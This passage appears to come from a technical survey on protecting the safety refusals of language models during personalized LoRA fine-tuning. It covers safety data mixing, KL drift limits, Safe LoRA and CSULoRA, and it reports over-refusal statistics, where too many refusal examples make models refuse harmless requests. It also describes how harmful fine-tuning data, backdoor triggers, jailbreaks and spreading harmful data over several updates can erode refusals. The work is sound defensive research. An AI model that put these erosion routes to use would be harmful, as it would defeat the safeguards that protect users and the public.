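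The best choice of safety examples may also depend on the user. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, found that different training data put different parts of a model's safety at risk. Their method therefore selects the safety examples and the user's examples together, and updates the safety selection during training. On models with one to eight billion weights, it raised the average safety score by at least 5.10 points over the best competing method. The selection has to be run again for every user.

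Too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests, a problem that attack success rates don't measure. With 2,000 safety examples in the mixture, Bianchi and colleagues' model refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports the same problem after heavy use of safety data in fine-tuning. Bianchi and colleagues' 2,000 examples made up 9.1% of the mixture, the same share as the ten examples in Hsu and colleagues' most successful run, so the share alone evidently doesn't determine what a model learns.

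If Marta's assistant has been trained on hundreds of refusals about insurance fraud, it may also refuse to help her claim for real damage from the leak in her flat. The usual remedy is to add training examples that give helpful answers to harmless requests resembling harmful ones. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) cites evidence that training on both kinds of example improves safety and reduces needless refusals, but it describes the problem as unresolved because many models still refuse too much on harder tests.

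### Short personal histories

These quantities have different effects when the training data comes from one person. Suppose Marta has 300 emails and notes. If the provider adds a standard set of 1,000 safety examples, refusals make up 77% of her training data, and each training pass includes more than four times as many examples as her data alone. If the provider limits safety examples to 5% of the total, it can add only 16, hardly enough to cover the main categories of harm.

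*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested similar proportions, although its data came from general collections and its refusals followed a special design. It mixed 1,000 safety examples with varying numbers of harmless ones, so that safety examples made up 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of the mixture. The 80% mixture had 250 harmless examples, about the size of a personal history. Higher safety shares helped refusals survive later fine-tuning but gradually worsened the model's ordinary answers, and the highest shares brought no meaningful gain in safety immediately after training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found much the same trade-off with 4,000 safety examples and between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones.

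A provider could avoid part of the problem by keeping several thousand safety examples and drawing a fresh 16 for each pass through Marta's data. Five passes would then train the adapter on 80 different refusals, while safety examples would still make up only 5% of each pass. A short history may not need much protection anyway. In Guo, Chen and colleagues' LoRA runs on the released Llama model, training on 5,000 harmless examples weakened refusals, but training on 100 did not. The amount of safety data should therefore grow with the user's history rather than stay fixed.

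### When the user supplies the other half

A determined user can't remove the provider's safety examples but does control the rest of the training data. If the provider always adds the same number of examples, the user can dilute them by uploading more data. The provider can prevent this by adding a fixed share instead. *SPARD* (2026) found that carefully chosen safety examples gave strong protection against harmful training data when they made up 3% to 10% of the mixture. It also used a correction to the weight updates, so those percentages don't apply to mixing alone.

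The harder problem is that the model can do well on the combined loss by learning to tell the two sets of examples apart. It can then answer the sort of harmful request in the user's data while refusing the sort in the provider's. The secret prompt uses this deliberately, by making the string the feature that separates the two sets. A user could exploit it too, with data unlike anything in the safety set, and the disguised maths problems suggest that refusals don't spread reliably to unfamiliar forms of request. A user who guessed the secret string could also train against it, which is partly why Wang and colleagues chose random tokens.

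Harmful training data can also weaken safety when there is little of it and it is hard to see. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) tested ordinary fine-tuning on data in which 1% of the examples concealed harmful content, and attack success reached 31.8%. The paper's defence cut this to 16.3%.

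## Limiting how far a personalized model may drift from its base

Safety examples work best on requests that resemble them, so a provider can also limit how far training moves the model from its base, whatever the user's data contains. If the base model refuses a request, an adapted model kept close to the base should refuse it too. The strength of this protection depends on how the provider measures the distance and which prompts it uses to measure it.

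### The penalty and its solution

The usual measure is KL divergence, the penalty in the personal reward formula. Written out for a request x, with π for the adapted model, π_base for the base model and a sum over every possible response y, it is

KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / π_base(y | x) ]

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as the adapted model gives more probability to responses the base model rarely produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the base model gives a response half the time and the adapted model always gives it, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

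In this notation, training with a personal reward model r_u maximizes

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r_u(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_base)

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty work much like a limit.

The solution has a simple form. Define

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) exp(r_u(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r_u = β log(π* / π_base) + β log Z, and putting this into J leaves

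J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is optimal for the provider. Ideal training therefore multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. A response that the base model rarely gives stays rare unless its reward is large compared with β.

### What a limit guarantees

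Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer to some request with probability p = 0.1%, and the adapted model does so with probability q. Sorting all responses into harmful and harmless can't increase the divergence, so a limit of κ nats on that request implies

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ κ

With κ = 0.1, q can be at most about 3.7%. With κ = 1, it can reach 22%.

The penalty also sets a second ceiling on the probability of a harmful answer if the rewards have a fixed range. If they run from 0 to 1, the worst case is a user's reward model that gives every harmful answer 1 and everything else 0. With β = 0.2, training then multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 0.1% to about 13%. With β = 1 the probability would rise only to 0.27%, but with β = 0.1 it would reach 96%. A provider that halves β to get stronger personalization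 can therefore lose nearly all of the guarantee. Rewards without a fixed range give no such ceiling. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty fails to contain reward errors when very large errors are not rare enough.

Both ceilings also depend on how safe the base model was. The released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 6.2% of the harmful requests in one of the tests described earlier. An average drift of 0.1 nats on those requests could raise that rate to about 19%, and the reward ceiling with β = 0.2 would be 91%. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes the related point that staying close to a base model that imitates someone trustworthy doesn't guarantee staying close to that person.

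The larger gap arises because training normally averages the penalty over the user's prompts. If 0.1% of them are harmful and the limit is an average of 0.1 nats, the model could drift by 100 nats on the harmful ones if it didn't drift on the rest. Turning a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer into a certainty takes only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which adds 0.0069 to the average. A model that answered every harmful request could therefore pass the check while using only 7% of the limit. Marta's emails contain no harmful requests, so a penalty computed on them doesn't measure her adapter's refusals.

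*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) guarantees that an average drift of κ over a fixed collection of prompts changes the rate of harmful responses by at most √(κ/2), which is about 22 percentage points for κ = 0.1. This bound is looser than the calculation above and holds only for the prompts on which the provider measured the drift, so the provider should measure drift on its own collection of harmful requests. This requires nothing from the user. Penalizing drift on these requests during training would resemble mixing in safety examples, except that the model would learn to match the base model's probabilities instead of a written refusal.

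Some evidence suggests that drift on the user's own prompts predicts losses elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the amount a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the base, measured on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96, so drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27) across its models, methods and datasets, and some models that drifted further forgot less. It also notes that much of the evidence in *RL's Razor* came from synthetic tasks. If the relationship is as weak as an R² of 0.27, a provider can't conclude that a model's refusals are intact because it drifted little on someone's emails.

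Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own responses, keeps the model closer to its base than training on fixed examples does. Training with a personal reward model might therefore cause less accidental forgetting than training an adapter on the user's writing, provided the rewards don't favour harmful answers.

### KL penalties in practice

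Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared a KL penalty with five other ways of training on the same harmless data. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 on school maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. They then sent harmful requests inside five jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals, for instance by asking for a Wikipedia article on the forbidden topic. A classifier scored the responses. These are the average attack success rates across all the jailbreaks and amounts of training:

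| Training method | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional training | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to half the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked for it. Conditional training puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt. DPO and ORPO train the model on pairs of better and worse responses. In this experiment the worse responses included unsafe ones, so ORPO's lead on maths may come from safety data that ordinary fine-tuning and training with the KL penalty did not use.

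According to the paper's abstract, KL regularization substantially reduces vulnerability at larger training budgets, but the averages across budgets show no clear benefit over ordinary fine-tuning. On maths, the KL penalty had the highest attack success of all six methods, and its confidence interval (9.9% to 13.1%) doesn't overlap with that of ordinary fine-tuning (7.3% to 9.7%). On the other three subjects, the differences from ordinary fine-tuning are well within the error. Averaging could hide a benefit that appears only late in training, but then the penalty must have done worse earlier.

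The most likely reason is that the penalty was too weak to matter. Its coefficient was 0.001, so a drift of 10 nats would add only 0.01 to the loss. The printed loss also subtracts the KL term, which would reward drift if the code did the same. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because models trained with the penalty showed no measurable rise on questions about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, while ordinary fine-tuning raised those scores at the largest budgets. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that every KL penalty protects refusals, but it didn't test a strong one.

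Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tested KL penalties by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 news-classification examples and 500 harmful ones. Attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 95% without a defence and still 73% with a penalty covering the whole vocabulary.

A penalty on drift compares the personalized model's predictions with the base model's, word by word, along the training text. When that text is a harmful answer, the base model would never have started it. But once the answer is under way, the base model may also predict more harmful text, so matching its predictions does little to preserve the refusal.

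### Protecting the first few tokens

Refusals seem to depend heavily on how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, report that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the same requests, but to 2.1% when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model gave harmful responses 42.1% of the time.

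Qi and colleagues therefore limited drift mainly at the start of each response. At each position t, their method multiplies the usual training gradient by

w_t = 2 / (1 + R_t^β_t)

where R_t is the adapted model's probability for the next training token divided by the base model's probability for it, and β_t sets the strength of the limit at that position. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Training starts with R_t = 1 and so w_t = 1, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Once a token has become three times as likely as in the base model, the gradient falls to 20% of its normal size at positions two to five, but only to 94% later in the response. The limit is soft, since w_t never reaches zero and longer training can still push past it.

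For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the results were:

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, limited | Task score, ordinary | Task score, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Obedient-agent examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Backdoor examples, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
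| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The method gave up little on the harmless tasks except maths, where it lost about a quarter of the improvement that ordinary training brought.

Later tests by other teams were less consistent. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained five newer models on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Attack success was about 97% with ordinary fine-tuning, 86% to 89% with Vaccine, which hardens the model beforehand, and 4% to 14% with the first-token limit. With a backdoor trigger, however, attack success under the first-token limit reached 46% on one model. Wang and colleagues got much worse results with the limit when they trained a Qwen model on maths data with 10% harmful examples. Attack success on HarmBench was 80%, and maths accuracy was 55.95%, slightly below where it had started and far below the 81.65% from ordinary training.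 The two teams used different data, training settings and judges, and nobody has established which difference matters, so a provider would have to test the limit on its own model.

Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, protects particular tokens wherever they occur. It finds the 50 tokens whose probability safety training raises most on harmful requests, and applies the KL penalty only to those. In the news experiment, this lowered attack success from 73% to 69%, and giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the comparison to mix in the base model's predictions for the response so far with the user's request removed. A final adjustment, which fades out this mixing later in the response, brought attack success to 13.5%. Accuracy stayed within about a point throughout.

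A third approach is to strengthen the penalty only when the training data looks dangerous. Goel and colleagues argue that any fixed penalty will be too weak for harmful examples or too strong for harmless ones. They estimate the risk s of each batch, from 0 to 1, using either a judge model or a small classifier run on the model's internal activations. The KL term's share of the loss then rises from a minimum to a maximum in proportion to s. Attacks succeeded between 1.7% and 9.1% of the time in the harmful-data test, and at most 18% of the time with a backdoor trigger.

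This approach suits a provider worried about determined users. It helps Marta much less, because her emails would look safe and the penalty would stay near its minimum throughout her training. If harmless data can weaken refusals, that minimum must be high enough to preserve them.

The token methods have a different drawback for Marta. Much of a person's style appears in the opening words, so a limit on the first five tokens would make the adapter slower to learn how she greets people. PACT leaves most greetings alone, but its ten most important tokens include "I", "can", "but" and the comma, which are common in anyone's writing.

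### Limiting movement in the weights

The provider can also penalize distance in the weights, for example by adding λ‖θ − θ_base‖² to the training loss. For a small weight change u, the two measures of drift have a simple relation:

KL ≈ ½ uᵀFu

F is a matrix that records how strongly each direction of weight change affects the model's outputs on the training prompts. Where F is close to zero, the weights can move a long way with almost no increase in KL. A change that affected only refusals by Marta's model would lie in such a direction, since it wouldn't show up on any of her emails. A penalty on weight distance applies equally in all directions, so it would limit this change, but it also limits every harmless change she wants. It also misses changes that happen outside the weights. In the earlier example where a reward model picked the best of 16 responses, failures rose from 5% to 56%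 without any training, a KL drift of at least one nat.

Plain weight penalties have performed poorly in tests. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, the two harmless instruction sets from the earliest experiments. They counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. On Dolly, the penalty lowered attack success only from 15.96% to 14.42%, while the score for ordinary usefulness fell from 4.46 to 3.81 out of 10. On Alpaca, attack success stayed at 18.46% and usefulness fell by even more. However, the researchers also found that attack success tended to rise with distance from the original weights, and that random noise destroyed refusals before it destroyed general ability. Distance therefore seems a reasonable warning sign, even though penalizing it directly didn't work here.

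Changing the training settings worked better. Larger batches, a lower learning rate and more gradient accumulation (combining several batches before each update) cut attack success on Dolly to 4.62% and raised usefulness to 4.89. On Alpaca, attack success fell to 8.08% and usefulness dropped slightly. Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA cut attack success on Dolly to 3.72%. All of these changes are cheap for a provider, but they helped much less against WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, where attack success fell from 57.50% to 48.85% with better settings and 44.40% with LoRA.

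Adapter rank and step counts are crude limits on drift. An adapter's rank restricts how many independent directions its update can combine, but not how far the update can move the weights along any of them. A cap on steps would have to be extremely low to prevent harmful data from making the model unsafe. In Qi and colleagues' runs with 100 harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

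Kim and colleagues' main proposal is to average the weights during training. After each step, the method updates a running average,

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ_t

where θ_t is the newly trained model, and the provider keeps the average. With η = 0.25, attack success on Dolly was 2.70% and usefulness 4.33, slightly below ordinary training. With η = 0.4, attack success was zero but usefulness dropped to 3.29. On WildJailbreak the averaged Llama model still failed 37.25% of the time.

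The formula doesn't explain these results very well. Each step multiplies the original model's share by η, so with η = 0.25 that share would fall below one in a million after ten steps, and the average would be almost identical to the latest weights. If training instead continued from the average, the effect would be close to lowering the learning rate by a quarter. The implementation may differ from the printed formula, or other training settings may account for some of the gain. A provider that wants to stay near the original model would do better to give it a fixed share of the average.

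### How much drift personalization needs

A limit tight enough to preserve refusals might also prevent the personalization. Suppose Marta's base model gives short answers 20% of the time and she wants them 90% of the time. That change requires at least 1.15 nats of drift on each request, and a limit of 0.1 nats would cap short answers at about 40%. But a limit loose enough to allow 90%, if it applied equally to every prompt, would also let harmful answers rise from 0.1% to more than 22%.

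A single drift limit for all requests is therefore a poor tradeoff. The provider can allow several nats of drift on ordinary requests and almost none on harmful ones, because Marta's preference for short answers doesn't require changing whether the model helps with fraud. It could also leave the drift limit loose and constrain harm separately, using a harm model shared by all users that scores how harmful a response is. Either way, the provider needs to recognize harmful requests, including ones that look as ordinary as Marta's insurance question.

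The task scores in these experiments give only limited reassurance about personalization. Summaries, database queries and maths have right answers or reference texts, and a model can often improve at them while keeping most of its style, which is what personalization changes. The experiments also trained models on shared datasets, so they don't show how much of one person's voice a model could learn under a given limit.

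### Many small updates

Monthly updates can carry a model past a drift limit over time, just as they can carry it past a cap on training. If each month's training may move the model up to 0.1 nats from the previous month's adapter, the probability of a given harmful answer could rise from 0.1% to 3.7% after one month, 15% after two and 33% after three, even though every month stays within the limit.

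The reward formula has the same weakness. If the provider uses last month's model as the reference and the reward model hasn't changed, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again. After n rounds the total factor is exp(n × reward/β), the same as training once with β/n. With β = 1, the ceiling is 0.27% after one round and over 99% after twelve.

These are worst cases, since ordinary updates might partly cancel out. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they would. It found that during harmless fine-tuning, the loss of safety accompanied a growing drift of the weights in directions linked to harmful behaviour. SafeAnchor, a method cited in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026), aims to counter this kind of cumulative erosion. A user could also exploit a monthly limit by spreading harmful training data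 over several updates.

The provider can keep small updates from adding up to a large drift by always measuring from the original base model. This is easy with adapters, because switching the adapter off restores the base model. Goel and colleagues do this to compute the base model's predictions in advance. The drawback is that all updates share one limit. Once a user's adapter reaches it, the adapter can learn a new habit only by losing some of an old one.

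## Repairing a finished personal adapter

A provider can also train a personal adapter without safety constraints, then correct its weights before anyone uses it. The simplest corrections need neither safety examples nor the user's data, so they would work even if the provider has deleted the adapter's training data. However, it is hard to separate what weakens refusals from what captures the user's style using only the weights.

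### How Safe LoRA works

Safe LoRA, the method that Hsu and colleagues proposed, relies on each layer's alignment matrix, the safety-trained weights minus the pretrained ones:

V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

Hsu and colleagues treat V as the direction of safe behaviour, and they suspect that updates in other directions cause the model to stop refusing harmful requests. V also reflects everything else the model learned after pretraining, including how to hold a conversation. When they computed V using a chat model they had deliberately made harmful instead of the pretrained model, the repaired models were about as safe as before.

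Once training has produced an update ΔW = ABᵀ for a layer, Safe LoRA builds a projection matrix from V:

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying the update by Ĉ keeps the part that lies along V's columns and drops the rest. Safe LoRA then measures how similar the update is to its projected version:

s = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A similarity of 1 means the projection left the update's direction unchanged. If s is below a chosen threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces the layer's update with ĈΔW. Otherwise it keeps the original update.

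Suppose a layer has two outputs, V's only direction is (1, 0), and the update is the single column (0.3, 0.9). Its projection is (0.3, 0). The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is 0.09 / (0.949 × 0.3) = 0.316, which is below a threshold of 0.35, so the projection replaces the update. This removes the 0.9 whether it made the model more likely to help with fraud or taught it how the user signs emails. An update of (0.34, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.353, so it would keep its 0.9.

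### A problem with the algebra

In this example V covers one direction out of two. In the Llama-2-7B-Chat layers that Hsu and colleagues adapted, V is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, and the difference between two sets of trained weights will almost certainly have full rank, meaning that its columns span the whole space. V then has an inverse, and the formula collapses:

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

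Multiplying by the identity matrix I leaves an update unchanged, so every update would have a similarity of 1 and Safe LoRA would never repair anything. If V has more columns than rows, VᵀV has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that this exact formula worked. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model scored 4.66 for harmfulness without the repair and 1.18 with it, on a scale from 1 to 5. An identity matrix could not have caused this drop, which the paper doesn't explain. Rounding may be the cause, because inverting VᵀV magnifies small errors when V is very weak in some directions.

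The paper also gives a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. Its main result for harmful data probably uses this formula, since the scores match those it lists for C and differ from those for Ĉ. The faster formula avoids the collapse, but it isn't a true projection, which would give the same result whether applied once or twice. C multiplies the part of the update along each of V's directions by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's strength in that direction. If V in the example had a strength of 0.5 instead of 1, the update would become (0.15, 0), although the similarity would still be 0.316. If V were equally strong in all 4,096 directions, ‖V‖ would be 64σ, and C would multiply everything the adapter had learned, good and bad, by σ/64.

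### What Safe LoRA achieved

Hsu and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters and again identified refusals by looking for stock phrases. For the harmful and Alpaca data, the task score is GPT-4's rating out of 10 on a conversation test. For the other data, it is the percentage overlap with reference summaries.

| Model | Training data | Attack success, unrepaired | Attack success, repaired | Task score, unrepaired | Task score, repaired |
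|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 3.03% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 86.67% | 6.67% | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66% | 49.79% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Summaries only | 9.70% | 3.94% | 49.57% | 50.96% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 94.85% | 6.36% | 5.85 | 5.05 |
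| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 20.61% | 10.30% | 49.37% | 49.04% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries only | 7.27% | 6.97% | 49.04% | 47.64% |
| Gemma | Summaries and 100 harmful examples | 93.33% | 32.42% | 49.95% | 46.49% |

The 3.03% attack success rate in the first row is weak evidence about personalization, because the repair may have erased the adapter. The same model had the same rate before any training, with a task score of 6.31. Hsu and colleagues repaired every layer in this run instead of applying a threshold, and the faster formula can shrink an update to almost nothing. The repaired Llama-3 model also ended close to where it had started (7.27% and 5.18). Erasing a purely harmful adapter is the right outcome, but a provider can achieve it without any repair by switching the adapter off.

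The summarization runs are more informative because training produced a gain worth keeping, raising Llama 2's summary score from 34% to about 50%. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA changed only 7 of the adapter's 64 updates and kept nearly all of that gain. The run on harmless summaries is closest to Marta's case, and there the repair more than halved attack success without making the summaries worse.

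On Llama 3, the repair had to change about 35% of the updates and still did slightly worse than mixing safety examples into the training data. Mixing left attack success at 8.48% after training on the summaries with harmful examples. After purely harmful training, mixing was again safer (3.64% attack success) and had the better task score (5.82). Hsu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's weaker safety training makes its alignment matrix less effective. The Gemma model still answered almost a third of the harmful requests after repair.

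Choosing how many layers to repair is also difficult. In a further experiment, Hsu and colleagues repaired 7, 18 and 34 layers when 10%, 30% and 50% of the data was harmful, respectively. Attack success after repair stayed between 8.79% and 12%. A provider doesn't know how much of a user's data is harmful, so it would need a threshold that selects the right number of layers automatically. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *CSULoRA* that the released Safe LoRA code uses a default threshold of 0.5, well above the 0.35 in the summarization runs.

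### Shrinking updates instead of cutting them

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' method, CSULoRA, keeps the alignment matrix but replaces the threshold with gradual shrinkage. It also avoids the collapse to the identity matrix by using only V's strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of V's total squared size. It finds these directions among both the inputs and the outputs of a layer.

Let P_L and P_R be the projections onto the chosen output and input directions. The part of the update that overlaps with both, P_L ΔW P_R, stays as it is. The rest splits into three blocks: one that overlaps only on the output side, one only on the input side, and one on neither. For each block ΔW_b, the method looks for a replacement X that minimizes

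½‖X − ΔW_b‖² + ½λ_b‖X‖²

The first term penalizes changing the block, and the second penalizes keeping it. Setting the derivative to zero gives X − ΔW_b + λ_b X = 0, so

X = ΔW_b / (1 + λ_b)

The penalty λ_b is the block's squared size divided by the sum of the overlapping part's squared size and 5% of the whole update's squared size. A block therefore shrinks more when it is large compared with the overlapping part.

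If the input side overlaps completely in the earlier example, the squared sizes are 0.09 for the overlapping part, 0.81 for the rest and 0.90 in total. Adding 5% of the total, 0.045, to the denominator gives λ = 0.81 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 6. The update (0.3, 0.9) becomes (0.3, 0.129), where Safe LoRA would have made it (0.3, 0). The update (0.34, 0.9), which Safe LoRA left unchanged, becomes (0.34, 0.150). Because of the 5% term, no block shrinks to less than 1/21 of its original size.

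The corrected update can have up to twice the adapter's original rank, so the method's last step replaces it with the closest update of the original rank. This can slightly alter even the overlapping part that the formula preserves.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested CSULoRA on two small models. They trained rank-16 adapters on 1,000 unsafe examples and 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions, then measured attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The task score is average accuracy on a separate instruction-following test. RESTA, one of the methods they compared, adds a fixed safety vector to the trained weights.

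| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, attack success | Llama, task score | Gemma-3-4B-it, attack success | Gemma, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.69% | 73.57% | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96% | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| Safe LoRA, threshold 0.5 | 62.12% | 80.89% | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| RESTA | 5.19% | 66.47% | 6.54% | 63.57% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% | 1.35% | 85.78% |

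CSULoRA made both models slightly safer than they had been before training. It kept all of the improvement from training on Gemma and about 60% of it on Llama. Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but didn't help on Llama with the same threshold, so a provider that relied on the default setting could easily believe it had repaired adapters when it hadn't. When the threshold was lowered to 0.35, Safe LoRA changed the adapters very little.

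Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and tasks, and that they identified refusals by their wording, which doesn't show how harmful an answer is. The alignment matrix may be noisy or mixed up with learning unrelated to safety, and they cite doubts about whether safety has separate directions in the weights at all. They give no formal guarantee, and each result comes from a single random seed. They included unsafe examples because harmless training weakened refusals too inconsistently to study, so it remains unclear how well CSULoRA would repair an adapter like Marta's.

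Arazzi and colleagues got far worse results when they ran CSULoRA on adapters for eight professional subjects, where it lowered attack success only from 54.14% to 43.63%. They also tested Safe LoRA, giving it a safe version of each adapter to work from, but it still left attack success at 53.71%, down from 71.39%. Like Marchenko Breneur and colleagues in their test of Safe LoRA, they were promoting a rival method. They trained their adapters for up to 500 passes through the data, compared with three for the adapters in the CSULoRA paper, and the longer training may have caused damage that is harder to repair.

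### Loading a second adapter for safety

A provider can instead leave the personal adapter unchanged and load a separate safety adapter beside it. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* trains such a LoRA adapter on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, each paired with a safe response, without any ordinary data. On WildJailbreak, the collection of disguised harmful requests, attack success fell from 40.05% to 7.80% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 18.30% to 0.45% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 56.70% to 7.15% on a Mistral model.

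The Qwen and Llama models lost less than 2% of their scores for conversation, knowledge, maths and code. Mistral lost about 5% in conversation and 6% in knowledge. Training all of Llama's weights on the same safety data cut its knowledge score from 54.48 to 9.34. None of these scores directly measures needless refusals, the obvious risk of training only on refusals.

A provider can also extend the protection as it discovers new jailbreaks. When the researchers split the jailbreaks into three groups and added one group at a time, Llama's attack success rate fell to 10.80%, then 5.75%, then 1.50%. Qwen's final rate was 14.55%, roughly twice the rate after training on all the jailbreaks at once. The researchers added the safety adapters to the released models and did not include a personal adapter in these tests.

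The safety adapter can differ from user to user. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) generates one from the safety policies that should apply to a user. It converts the text of each policy, on privacy or violence for example, into a list of numbers and combines the lists for the active policies. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another model's weights, then turns the result into a set of LoRA matrices that every layer of the model shares. Pathmanathan and Huang trained the hypernetwork on responses that the model had written with and without the policies in its prompt, so that the generated adapter would reproduce the effect of the policy text.

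With the adapter and every policy on, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights gave safe responses to 90.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 70.8% without the adapter and 87.5% with the policies written into the prompt. For the model with 7 billion weights, the rates were 97.6%, 80.0% and 93.6%. The adapter also cut the larger model's average tokens per request from 2,082 to 577, because the policies no longer took up space in the prompt.

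Switching a policy off made the models less safe on that subject, as intended, although they still refused many violent requests because of their original training. The switches weren't fully independent, because turning off two of three policies changed how often the third appeared in the larger model's reasoning by as much as 34%.

This flexibility is risky for safety constraints, which should hold for every user. Pathmanathan and Huang say policies might differ between users because of location, age and personal preferences. A provider could reasonably vary a policy on sexual content by age. But if Marta's preferences could switch off the policy on fraud, the system would be removing a refusal by design. The provider would have to keep some policies always on and let users choose only among the others.

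### How two adapters add and cancel

If A_u and B_u are the personal adapter's matrices and A_s and B_s the safety adapter's, a layer with both adapters turns an input x into

Wx + A_uB_uᵀx + A_sB_sᵀx

Suppose moving a layer's output in a certain direction makes a refusal more likely. On some harmful request, the safety adapter adds 0.5 in that direction and Marta's adapter subtracts 0.7. The total is −0.2, so together the adapters push the model towards answering, even though the safety adapter is working as it was trained to. If the two updates were exact opposites, they would cancel on every input. If they responded to different inputs, they wouldn't interfere within the layer, but each would still change what later layers receive.

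The provider could double the strength of the safety adapter, which would bring the total to +0.3. That would also double any push towards refusal on harmless requests, where Marta's adapter may not offset it. RESTA's results in the table above show that too much safety weight can make a model less useful. Both of its models were much safer than after ordinary training, but worse at following instructions than before any training.

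The order of training probably matters too. If the safety adapter is active while the personal adapter trains, a determined user's harmful examples will train the personal adapter to cancel it, because cancelling it lowers the training loss. Adding the safety adapter only afterwards prevents this direct adjustment. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues found that safety prompts protected better when added after training. Even so, a personal adapter trained to answer harmful requests may outweigh a safety adapter added later.

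### Rewriting the adapter with a trained network

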